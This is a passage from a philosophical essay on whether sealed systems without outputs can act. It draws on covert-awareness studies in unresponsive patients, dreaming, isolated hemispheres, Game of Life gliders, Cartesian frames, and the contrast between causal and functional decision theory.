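Patients in a *vegetative state* open their eyes and sleep and wake in cycles, but show no sign of awareness or purpose. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts how, in 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues examined a 23-year-old woman who was still in this state five months after a severe brain injury. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow in the brain.

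Drayson's *Intentional action and the post-coma patient* describes the procedure. The woman heard recorded instructions to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her house. After 30 seconds she heard an instruction to relax, and 30 seconds later the next task began. The researchers gave her each task ten times. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements, while imagining the house activates different areas. The woman's brain showed the same two patterns of activity as the brains of twelve healthy volunteers.

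Owen and colleagues concluded that she had followed the instructions on purpose and was therefore conscious. Drayson objects that a person can imagine something intentionally or find herself imagining it, and that the scans look the same either way. The word "tennis" might simply have made the woman think of tennis. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to know how brain activity differs between imagining tennis on purpose and imagining it without intending to, which Drayson thinks would be very hard to find out.

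A later study of 54 patients offers a partial answer. According to *Consensus on covert awareness*, five of them could do the imagery tasks, including two in a vegetative state, and one patient used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes-or-no questions about his life. If tennis stands for "yes" and the house for "no", the instructions don't determine which he should imagine, so he has to recall the answer and choose the matching image. That is much harder to explain as an automatic response to a word, though it is evidence about only that patient.

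Colin Klein's *Consciousness, Intention, and Command-Following in the Vegetative State* (2017) compares responsive patients to people with severe akinetic mutism, who cannot form and maintain intentions to act. Klein thinks that the patients are probably conscious, but that the scans don't show intentional agency. *Consciousness in the persistent vegetative state*, a discussion of his paper, points out that people with akinetic mutism can follow instructions and even answer questions if someone prompts them, but cannot form intentions of their own accord. This inability may not be enough reason to deny that they act, since a soldier who does only what his sergeant tells him to do still acts. But the soldier could have disobeyed, and a patient who cannot form an intention of her own may not be able to.

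In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) pooled data that six centres collected between 2006 and 2023. Of 241 patients who didn't visibly respond to commands, 60 (25%) responded on fMRI or on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. About half of those 60 had shown some visible sign of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes.

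The figure of 25% is uncertain in both directions. The tests missed 69 of 112 patients who visibly followed commands, so they probably missed some of the others as well. The proportion ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which recruited patients in different ways and gave them different tasks. In patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed little more often than expected by chance.

False positives are a further problem, at least for EEG. In *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026) rebuilt ten published tests for command-following and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no commands. Three of the tests classified between 14% and 23% of these patients as responding, while the other seven classified at most 6.9%. Repeating a test increased the chance of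 a false positive. One of the three classified 14% of patients as responding after one run, but 63% had at least one positive result in seven runs.

The three tests did detect real responses, and Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected one of them. Its false-positive rate fell to 0.8% in new patients, and it still detected 93% of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting. However, the rebuilt tests may differ from the originals, and a second reconstruction of two of them gave quite different results. The study also doesn't cover fMRI. Of the 60 patients whom Bodien and colleagues counted as responding, 11 had only fMRI, 13 had only EEG and 36 had both. So some of the 60 may be false positives, but problems with EEG cannot explain all of them.

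Some of these patients were trying to move. At some centres, the command was to open and close a hand, not to imagine doing so. *Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* reports a similar test, which uses light to measure blood oxygen in the brain. Patients were told to move their tongues, and eight of 23 clinically unresponsive patients showed brain activity in response. If these patients understood the command and tried to comply, they are closer than Landry's patient to the case the argument from trying needs, because no doctor had to hold any part of their bodies down. However, some patients who seem unresponsive do move slightly. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes facial movements that human observers can miss.

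The scanner also gives these patients an output, as the voltmeter did for the heating controller. The picture on the screen depends on what a patient imagines, so she can answer a question, which she couldn't do the day before. Definitions of action that require an effect on the environment describe this change well. But suppose she had also imagined playing tennis the evening before, alone in her room, because she was bored. She would not have been answering anyone, but it is hard to see why her imagining should count as something she did only if a scanner was on.

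### Running in a dream

Most vivid dreams occur in rapid eye movement (REM) sleep. During this stage, the brainstem blocks the nerve cells that drive most of the body's muscles, but not the eye muscles, so someone who dreams that she is running lies almost still.

In the 1960s Michel Jouvet and his colleagues damaged a small part of the brainstem in cats, which removed the block on movement during REM sleep. The sleeping cats got up, stalked and pounced, although there was no prey and they ignored what was in front of them. People with *REM sleep behaviour disorder*, which Carlos Schenck, Mark Mahowald and colleagues described in 1986, similarly punch, kick or jump out of bed while asleep. If someone wakes them, they often report a dream that fits their movements, such as fighting off an attacker.

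The natural explanation is that the brain also sends commands to move during ordinary dreams, and that the block normally stops them. The evidence is incomplete because cats can't report their dreams, many of the patients' movements are twitches that match no dream they report, and the patients' brains may send stronger commands than other people's.

Lucid dreamers, who know they are dreaming, can signal with their eyes, which the block on movement in REM sleep spares. In the 1970s Keith Hearne in England and Stephen LaBerge in the United States each asked lucid dreamers to move their eyes from side to side in an agreed pattern once they realised they were dreaming. The recordings showed the pattern during REM sleep. In 2021 Karen Konkoly and colleagues asked lucid dreamers to do simple sums, such as 8 minus 6. The dreamers gave the right answer, by moving their eyes or twitching their faces,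 in about 18% of attempts, and in most of the others they didn't respond.

These dreamers moved their eyes on purpose, so they had outputs and used them. They also did arithmetic, and a dreamer who works out that 8 minus 6 is 2 has subtracted, wherever she thinks she is. If calculating with closed eyes is an action when one is awake, there seems to be no reason to deny that it is one in a dream.

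Running in a dream is different, because the dreamer does not run. Ernest Sosa argues that dreaming is more like imagining than like being deceived, and that doing something in a dream, even making a decision, does not amount to actually doing it. Someone who dreams that he decides to rob a bank has no more decided to rob one than a novelist who imagines the decision. But Sosa's view fits ordinary dreams better than lucid ones. A lucid dreamer who remembers the agreed signal and decides to give it has made a real decision, and the recording of her eye movements confirms it.

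A dreamer who runs may at least be *trying* to run. If her brain sends the commands and the brainstem stops them, she is like Landry's patient in that she means to move, something blocks the movement, and she believes that she has moved. The disorder suggests what would happen without the block. Suppose a man with the disorder dreams of hitting an intruder and hits his wife. We don't blame him, but he may still have acted, since we also excuse people who make honest mistakes while awake. It may matter more that he couldn't have checked whether there was an intruder or considered whether to hit anybody. Dreamers who are not lucid seldom seem able to stop and think in this way, and someone who requires that ability of an agent will say that the man didn't act.

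Dreamed running resembles the modelled actions of the sealed Sondik machine in that the action affects what should come next. If the dreamer turns a corner, she expects a new street, and one appears. But the machine's hidden state need not exist, so its modelled action may have nothing to influence. In a dream, the same brain produces both the turn and the street, so the turn can cause what the dreamer sees next, although this happens entirely inside her head. Dreamed movement also has a trace in the brain that can be found without interpreting the dreamer's beliefs. In 2011 Martin Dresler and colleagues found that when lucid dreamers clenched a hand in a dream, activity increased in the part of the brain that controls the hand. So dreamed running is not running, but it may include a real attempt to run, which we could not find in the machine.

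### A hemisphere without connections

Surgeons treat some severe forms of epilepsy by *hemispherotomy*, an operation that disconnects the diseased hemisphere from the rest of the brain but leaves it in the skull with its blood supply. The hemisphere can then receive almost no signals from the senses and send almost none to the muscles. Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, found that the isolated cortex keeps producing slow waves like those of deep sleep while the patient is awake. People are mostly unconscious in deep sleep, so the waves are evidence against a second mind making plans in the isolated cortex. They don't rule it out, because people woken from deep sleep sometimes report dreams.

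### Past outputs and possible repairs

None of these people was ever a sealed system, and most of them could regain what they had lost. The table compares them with two versions of Sondik's machine.

| Case | Outputs in the past | What would restore them | Output that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landry's patient, with his limb held | yes | letting go | pull on the doctor's hand |
| Patient who follows commands in a scanner | yes | recovery, in some patients | the scanner's readings |
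| Dreamer in REM sleep | yes | waking up | eye movements and breathing |
| Disconnected hemisphere | yes | nothing known | readings from electrodes, while they are attached |
| Sondik's machine with its wire cut | yes | splicing the wire | none |
| Sondik's machine built without a terminal | no | there is nothing to restore | none |

Past outputs may matter because, according to James, nobody can make a movement voluntarily the first time. A child first has to make it by reflex or by accident, and only the memory of how it felt lets her intend it later. Landry's patient could will to raise his arm because he had raised it before. A creature like a Weather Watcher, which has never moved, would have no idea of a movement to will. James probably overstates this, since some people born without an arm or a leg feel a phantom one, and a few of them feel that they can move it. But these people have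 brains that evolved to control limbs, so they still differ greatly from a creature whose ancestors never had limbs.

The possibility of repair matters because it settles what someone is trying to do. When the doctor lets go, the patient's arm goes up rather than down, so the patient was trying to raise it. Splicing the wire of Sondik's machine would also show which output each state used to produce. But a machine that never had a terminal is in the same position as a Weather Watcher that never had legs.

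However, an event is not an attempt just because the system had outputs in the past or could be repaired. The heating controller with the cut wire once had outputs and could be repaired, but it still only changes its setting when the temperature changes. If there was an attempt, these facts make it possible to say what the system was trying to do.

A system that never had outputs therefore cannot easily try to move, but it might still think, and some of its thinking might be action. The woman who divides 1216 by 8 is performing a complete action, not a blocked attempt at something else. But she learned arithmetic by speaking and writing, and nobody has observed a thinker who learned it without either. To act in this way, a sealed machine would have to do what even Strawson counts as action, such as setting itself to a problem, keeping to it, or going back over a step that looked wrong.

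## How boundaries and predictions bear on having no effects

Whether a system affects its environment depends on where we draw the boundary between them. Someone who corrects a sum in her head changes nothing outside herself, while someone who corrects it on paper changes the paper. But if the second person is in a room that lets nothing in or out, she and her paper together form a sealed system, and her correction changes nothing outside it.

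### Robots in rooms and gliders on a grid

Suppose a robot in a closed room pushes a chair against the wall. If we draw the boundary around the robot, the chair is part of the environment and the robot has an output. If we draw it around the room, the chair is inside and nothing outside depends on the chair's position. Biehl and Polani's grouping rule gives the robot several actions and the room only one, although both descriptions cover the same events.

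The two results don't conflict, because one is about the robot and the other is about the room. The robot acts, but the room only contains something that acts, just as a theatre doesn't sing when a singer performs in it. A whole does sometimes get credit for what its parts do. For example, a company signs a contract when its director signs, because the law treats her signature as the company's. But nothing comparable makes it true that the room pushes the chair when the robot does.

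We can find outputs inside almost any sealed system by drawing a smaller boundary. The part of the cut Sondik machine that compares m with 0.1188 affects which formula the rest of the machine applies, and the spring in a sealed clock turns the gears. Few people would call the spring an agent, though it has outputs. If we instead draw a boundary around a person and everything she will ever affect, the resulting system has no outputs. The universe as a whole has no environment to affect. So either being part of a sealed system can't prevent something from acting, or nobody has ever acted.

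The argument about the robot doesn't help much with thinking. When the woman divides 1216 by 8 in her head, no smaller agent inside her does the calculating, so if the calculation is an action, it is *her* action. Anyone who holds that a whole sealed machine acts when it thinks needs a different argument.

Randall Beer's *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) studies a much simpler system in a closed world. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on now, or if it is on now and exactly two of them are. A *glider* is a pattern of five "on" cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal.

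Beer counts the "off" cells next to the glider's five "on" cells as part of the glider, because the glider keeps its form only if they are off. This choice affects which changes count as effects on the environment. If a glider consists only of its "on" cells, then on an empty grid it keeps switching on cells outside itself. With Beer's boundary, those cells belong to the glider before they come on, so the same change is internal.

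Another 24 cells surround this larger pattern, and they can be on or off in 16,777,216 combinations. Beer tried every combination on both forms of the glider, and more than 99.5% of them destroyed it. Some of the others turned it or reversed its direction. He remarks that an observer would interpret a series of these changes as actions, such as turning left. The glider also changes its surroundings. In one run, it moved away permanently after three disturbances and left behind a static square of "on" cells.

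The glider is in the same position as the robot, since it affects other cells while the grid as a whole affects nothing. *Bittorio revisited* (Beer, 2019) works out every possible life of a glider on sufficiently small grids and shows where these lives fit among the grid's possible states. A glider's left turn is thus part of a change in the grid's state, but nobody would say that the *grid* turned left. The glider may still not be acting, because it turns only when neighbouring cells disturb it, and Biehl and Polani require more for an action than the glider's continued existence.

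### What a sealed system can control

Scott Garrabrant's theory of *Cartesian frames* makes the choice of boundary explicit. A frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a rule that assigns a world a · e to each pair of options a and e. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020), the agent's options are ways it can choose to be rather than outputs, so frames are convenient for describing systems that have no outputs.

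A fact, such as "it is raining", corresponds to the set S of worlds in which it holds. Garrabrant's slides on *Cartesian Frames* (2020) define control in three steps:

- The agent can *ensure* S if it has an option a such that a · e is in S for every e.
- It can *prevent* S if it has an option a such that a · e is outside S for every e.
- It *controls* S if it can do both.

Suppose a sealed machine can end the day in state p or state q, and the weather outside can be rain or sun. If we describe worlds only by what happens outside the machine, the frame looks like this.

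| | Environment: rain | Environment: sun |
|---|---|---|
| Option p | rain | sun |
| Option q | rain | sun |

The machine can ensure only the set {rain, sun}. It can't prevent that set, which contains every world, so it controls nothing. The same is true of any frame in which all the rows are identical. If one row lies entirely inside a set S, so do all the others, and no option prevents S.

Now suppose the description of a world also includes the machine's final state.

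| | Environment: rain | Environment: sun |
|---|---|---|
| Option p | p and rain | p and sun |
| Option q | q and rain | q and sun |

"The machine ends in state p" now corresponds to the set of two worlds in the top row. Option p ensures this set and option q prevents it, so the machine controls whether it ends in p, but it still doesn't control the weather.

*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats options with identical results as the same act. The first table then has only one row, which agrees with Biehl and Polani's result that a sealed system has exactly one action. But the second table has two acts, even though it describes the same machine with the same boundary. The first table is a *coarse* version of the second, because it leaves out some of the facts. The paper's example is a set of worlds that records what Amy eats for lunch but not the colour of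 her socks. Amy chooses her socks whether or not anyone records them, and one could argue that the sealed machine likewise chooses its state.

Moving the boundary is a different operation. Garrabrant and colleagues compare an agent to a team whose choice combines its members' choices. They use the term *externalizing* for treating one member as the agent and moving the other members' choices into the environment. If we start with the closed room as the agent and externalize everything except the robot, the robot may control where the chair stands in the resulting frame, but only if the worlds include what happens inside the room. Whether a system "has no effects" therefore depends on where we draw the boundary and which facts we count as results.

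A system can lack control in this sense without being passive. In one of Garrabrant's examples, a person can choose whether to carry an umbrella, but in one possible environment a meteor has struck before she is born. She controls nothing, because she can neither ensure that she carries an umbrella nor prevent the meteor. Similarly, if we add a third column in which a power failure stops the sealed machine before it reaches either state, the machine no longer controls whether it ends in p. If we then assume that the power stays on, we remove that column and the machine regains this control.

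"Observing" also has an unusual meaning in this theory. An agent observes whether S holds if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when S holds and the second when it doesn't. An agent with only one option always meets this condition. So the machine in the first table, once we merge its two rows, counts as observing the weather even if no signal reaches it. In the second table, the machine doesn't observe the weather, because it has no option of ending in p if it rains and in q if the sun shines. A machine that received the weather as an input could have that option, and it would then control whether its state matched the weather.

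The second table supports sealed action only if we assume that the machine has two options. Garrabrant treats the agent's freedom to choose among its options as the most basic building block of the theory. We could just as easily give a sealed puddle the options "dry by noon" and "still wet at noon", and it would then control whether it dries. Frames show what follows from having options, so they can't show that a machine has any. A deterministic machine without inputs can reach only one state from a given starting state, and it isn't obvious that it could have chosen another.

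### Whether agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first making several choices, which they call a *reference frame*. They divide Barandiaran's conditions for agency into four: the system must be an individual, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs. They argue that each condition depends on a choice.

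To identify an individual, someone has to draw a boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of her or part of her surroundings. Similarly, a learning program's random number generator can lie on either side of the boundary. That choice also decides whether we can reinterpret the coin-tossing version of Sondik's machine as a spectator.

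To explain what it means to be the source of an action, they contrast a bird that flaps its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it. The movement seems to originate in the bird but not in the wall. They make this distinction precise using the causal models of Kenton and colleagues, whose results depend on the choice of variables.

It is too easy to attribute goals to a system. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. To exclude such goals, we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction.

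Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A system that always gives the same response to the same input adapts if changes in output count, but not if its rule for responding has to change. Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative to a frame because each of its four conditions is relative to one. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

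Their conclusion doesn't follow for every system. A system that fails one of the conditions in every frame is not an agent in any frame, however much the other conditions vary. A system without outputs has none to adapt to its inputs. So if an output has to make a difference outside the boundary, no choice of goals or variables can make such a system an agent by these four conditions once we have drawn the boundary around it. Where to draw the boundary remains an open question, as the robot in the closed room shows.

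In the preprint *A quantifiable information-processing hierarchy provides a necessary condition for detecting agency* (2025, posted January 2026), Kagan, Earp and colleagues object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system, so agency could no longer be an objective feature of anything. They also hold that a brain doesn't lose capacity for agency just because the body can't carry out what the brain intends. This fits the paralysed patients, although a brain that sends signals to unresponsive muscles still has outputs if we draw the boundary around the brain.

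Kagan and colleagues propose an internal test instead. They distinguish systems that only pass on or scale their inputs, systems that transform their inputs by a fixed rule, and systems whose rule changes as a result of what they have done. Being the last kind of system is necessary for agency but not sufficient. The adaptive controller with a cut wire could pass the test, since it changes its rule based on what follows each setting. Sondik's machine seems to fail because its four formulas never change.

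But this test also depends on how we describe the system. How Sondik's machine responds to input 1 depends on m, which depends on everything that has happened to the machine. The rule is fixed if we call m part of the state, but it changes with experience if we call m part of the rule. Kagan and colleagues put "classical on/off thermostats" in the first class and "bang bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in the second. This may be because only some thermostats remember their last setting, but the example suggests that an internal test doesn't avoid the problem that Abel and colleagues raise about adaptation.

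Frame-dependent claims can still be largely objective. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track, and neither is a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we fix the options and the worlds, anyone can calculate whether the machine controls "it ends in state p". Once we fix the boundary, we can test whether anything outside it depends on the machine's state.

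Some facts connect different frames. If a machine controls something under a coarse description, it also controls it under any finer one, because the finer description only divides the same worlds into smaller groups. Refining a description can also reveal control that was not visible under the coarse one. So it is consistent to say that the sealed machine controls its own state but nothing outside itself.

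The comparison with motion has a limit. Physicists can convert speeds between frames without deciding which frame shows whether the passenger is *really* moving. But people who ask whether a machine is an agent often want a single answer, for instance to decide whether to hold it responsible. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might select frames by how well they predict or explain, but they leave open which principles are defensible. The objection of Kagan and colleagues is strongest here. Relative facts about control are still facts, but we can't tell from them which ones matter for agency.

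### A predictor with a copy of the program

So far, a sealed system's effects have depended on where we draw the boundary or what we record. Something outside the system can also match its state without receiving any signal from it.

Suppose a sealed machine without inputs runs a deterministic program and will be in state p or state q at noon. An engineer has a copy of the program and knows the starting state. In the morning she runs the copy, and if it ends in p, she lights a lamp. At noon, the sealed machine is in p if and only if the lamp is lit.

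The machine still has no outputs, because swapping p for q at noon wouldn't change the lamp. The prediction doesn't create an entity action either, since an entity action must be unpredictable from outside. But the match would hold for any program the engineer copied correctly, so it isn't a coincidence like the sun warming a room just when a heater would have.

A central dispute in decision theory is whether a decision maker should take such a match into account. Suppose the program is designed to choose between p and q, and its description of the situation includes the engineer. Its goal gives 10 points for a lit lamp and 1 point for ending in q.

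| | Lamp lit | Lamp dark |
|---|---|---|
| Ends in p | 10 | 0 |
| Ends in q | 11 | 1 |

*Causal decision theory* recommends the option with the best expected effects. By noon the lamp is already lit or dark, and the machine can't change it. Since q gives one more point in either column, the machine should choose q. The engineer will have foreseen this and left the lamp dark, so the machine gets 1 point.

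*Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed as an alternative in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), recommends p. It treats a decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function that takes in beliefs and goals and yields a choice. On this theory, the decision maker should ask which output would have the best results, wherever something computes the function. The sealed machine and the engineer's copy compute the same function on the same starting state. If the function yields p, the machine ends in p and the lamp is lit, for 10 points. If it yields q, the lamp is dark, for 1 point. The other two cells in the table can't occur unless something goes wrong. If the engineer were right only 99% of the time, p would average 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 points and q would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 11 = 1.1.

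This is a small version of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss two psychological twins in separate rooms who can't communicate. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Causal decision theory recommends defecting, because neither twin can affect the other and defecting always adds $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating, because the twins reason the same way and will reach the same conclusion.

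Causal and functional decision theorists imagine different changes when they evaluate an option. A causal decision theorist imagines changing the physical act and everything it causes, while holding the rest fixed. A functional decision theorist imagines changing the *output of the function* and everything that depends on it, including the predictor's copy. Yudkowsky and Soares call this wider relation *subjunctive dependence*, which includes causal dependence as a special case. In a Cartesian frame, the causal theorist makes the lamp's state an option of the environment, so the machine doesn't control it. The functional theorist gives the function two options, "p and lit" and "q and dark", so the function controls whether the lamp is lit.

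### Whether the match is only a common cause

A causal theorist can say that the lamp and the machine match because they have a common cause, the writing of the program, which affects each through a separate causal path. Acting to improve one effect of a common cause doesn't improve the other. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also usually gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who enjoys smoking gains nothing by abstaining, since this wouldn't remove the lesion. On this objection, the machine likewise gains nothing by choosing p.

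They agree about smoking but deny that the predictor is like the lesion. The lesion causes cancer regardless of how anyone decides, whereas the predictor works out the decision itself. They imagine offering a causal decision theorist two binding commitments in advance. She would gladly commit to the choice that the predictor rewards, because this would change the prediction, but she would refuse to commit to not smoking, because this wouldn't change her risk of cancer.

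This shows that the two cases differ, but a causal theorist can explain why. A commitment made before the prediction helps cause it. Replacing the sealed machine's program before the engineer copied it would also have affected the lamp through ordinary causes. But it doesn't follow that the machine affects the lamp at noon. On this view, the programmer influenced the lamp and the sealed machine did not.

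Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a shared computation need not have a shared history. Two working calculators will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if humans built one and aliens built the other on the far side of the universe. Arithmetic explains the match, though Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether mathematical objects really exist. This is a better reply to the objection, because it shows that the match doesn't require a common cause. But neither calculator makes the sum 7336 or makes the other display it. The example shows that two systems can match without a causal connection, but not that either influences anything.

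Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge a gap in the theory. A deterministic function that yields p on a given input does so by logical necessity, so asking what would happen if it yielded q is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. They have no satisfactory account of such questions and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. Their formal version assumes that the decision maker already has a graph showing what depends on the function's output. They regard the difficulty as technical and point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be impossible. But the claim that the function *could* have yielded q is important here, because without it the function has only one option and controls nothing.

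Even if functional decision theory is right about how to choose, it doesn't give the sealed machine an output. Suppose a cosmic ray strikes the machine just before noon and flips it from p to q. The lamp stays lit, though it would have gone out if a wire had connected it to the machine. It would also be lit if someone had destroyed the machine at eleven. So the lamp depends on what the program yields, not on the state of this particular machine.

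If we interpret a sealed machine as having a model in which its action lights the lamp, that model still predicts correctly on every undisturbed run. The model is wrong only about what would happen if the machine departed from its program.

Dependence on a shared computation also cannot show that something is an agent. A meteorologist might calculate when a sealed puddle will dry and light a lamp at that time. If her calculation follows the same equations as the evaporation, one could say that the lamp and the puddle both depend on those equations, but that is no reason to say that the puddle chose when to dry. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is about how to decide, so it starts from something that already has beliefs, goals and options.

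If the program does decide, the engineer's copy runs it too, and the copy is not sealed, because she reads its result. If we draw a boundary around the machine and the copy together, this larger system has an output, just as the closed room contains a robot that moves a chair. But the output comes entirely from the copy.
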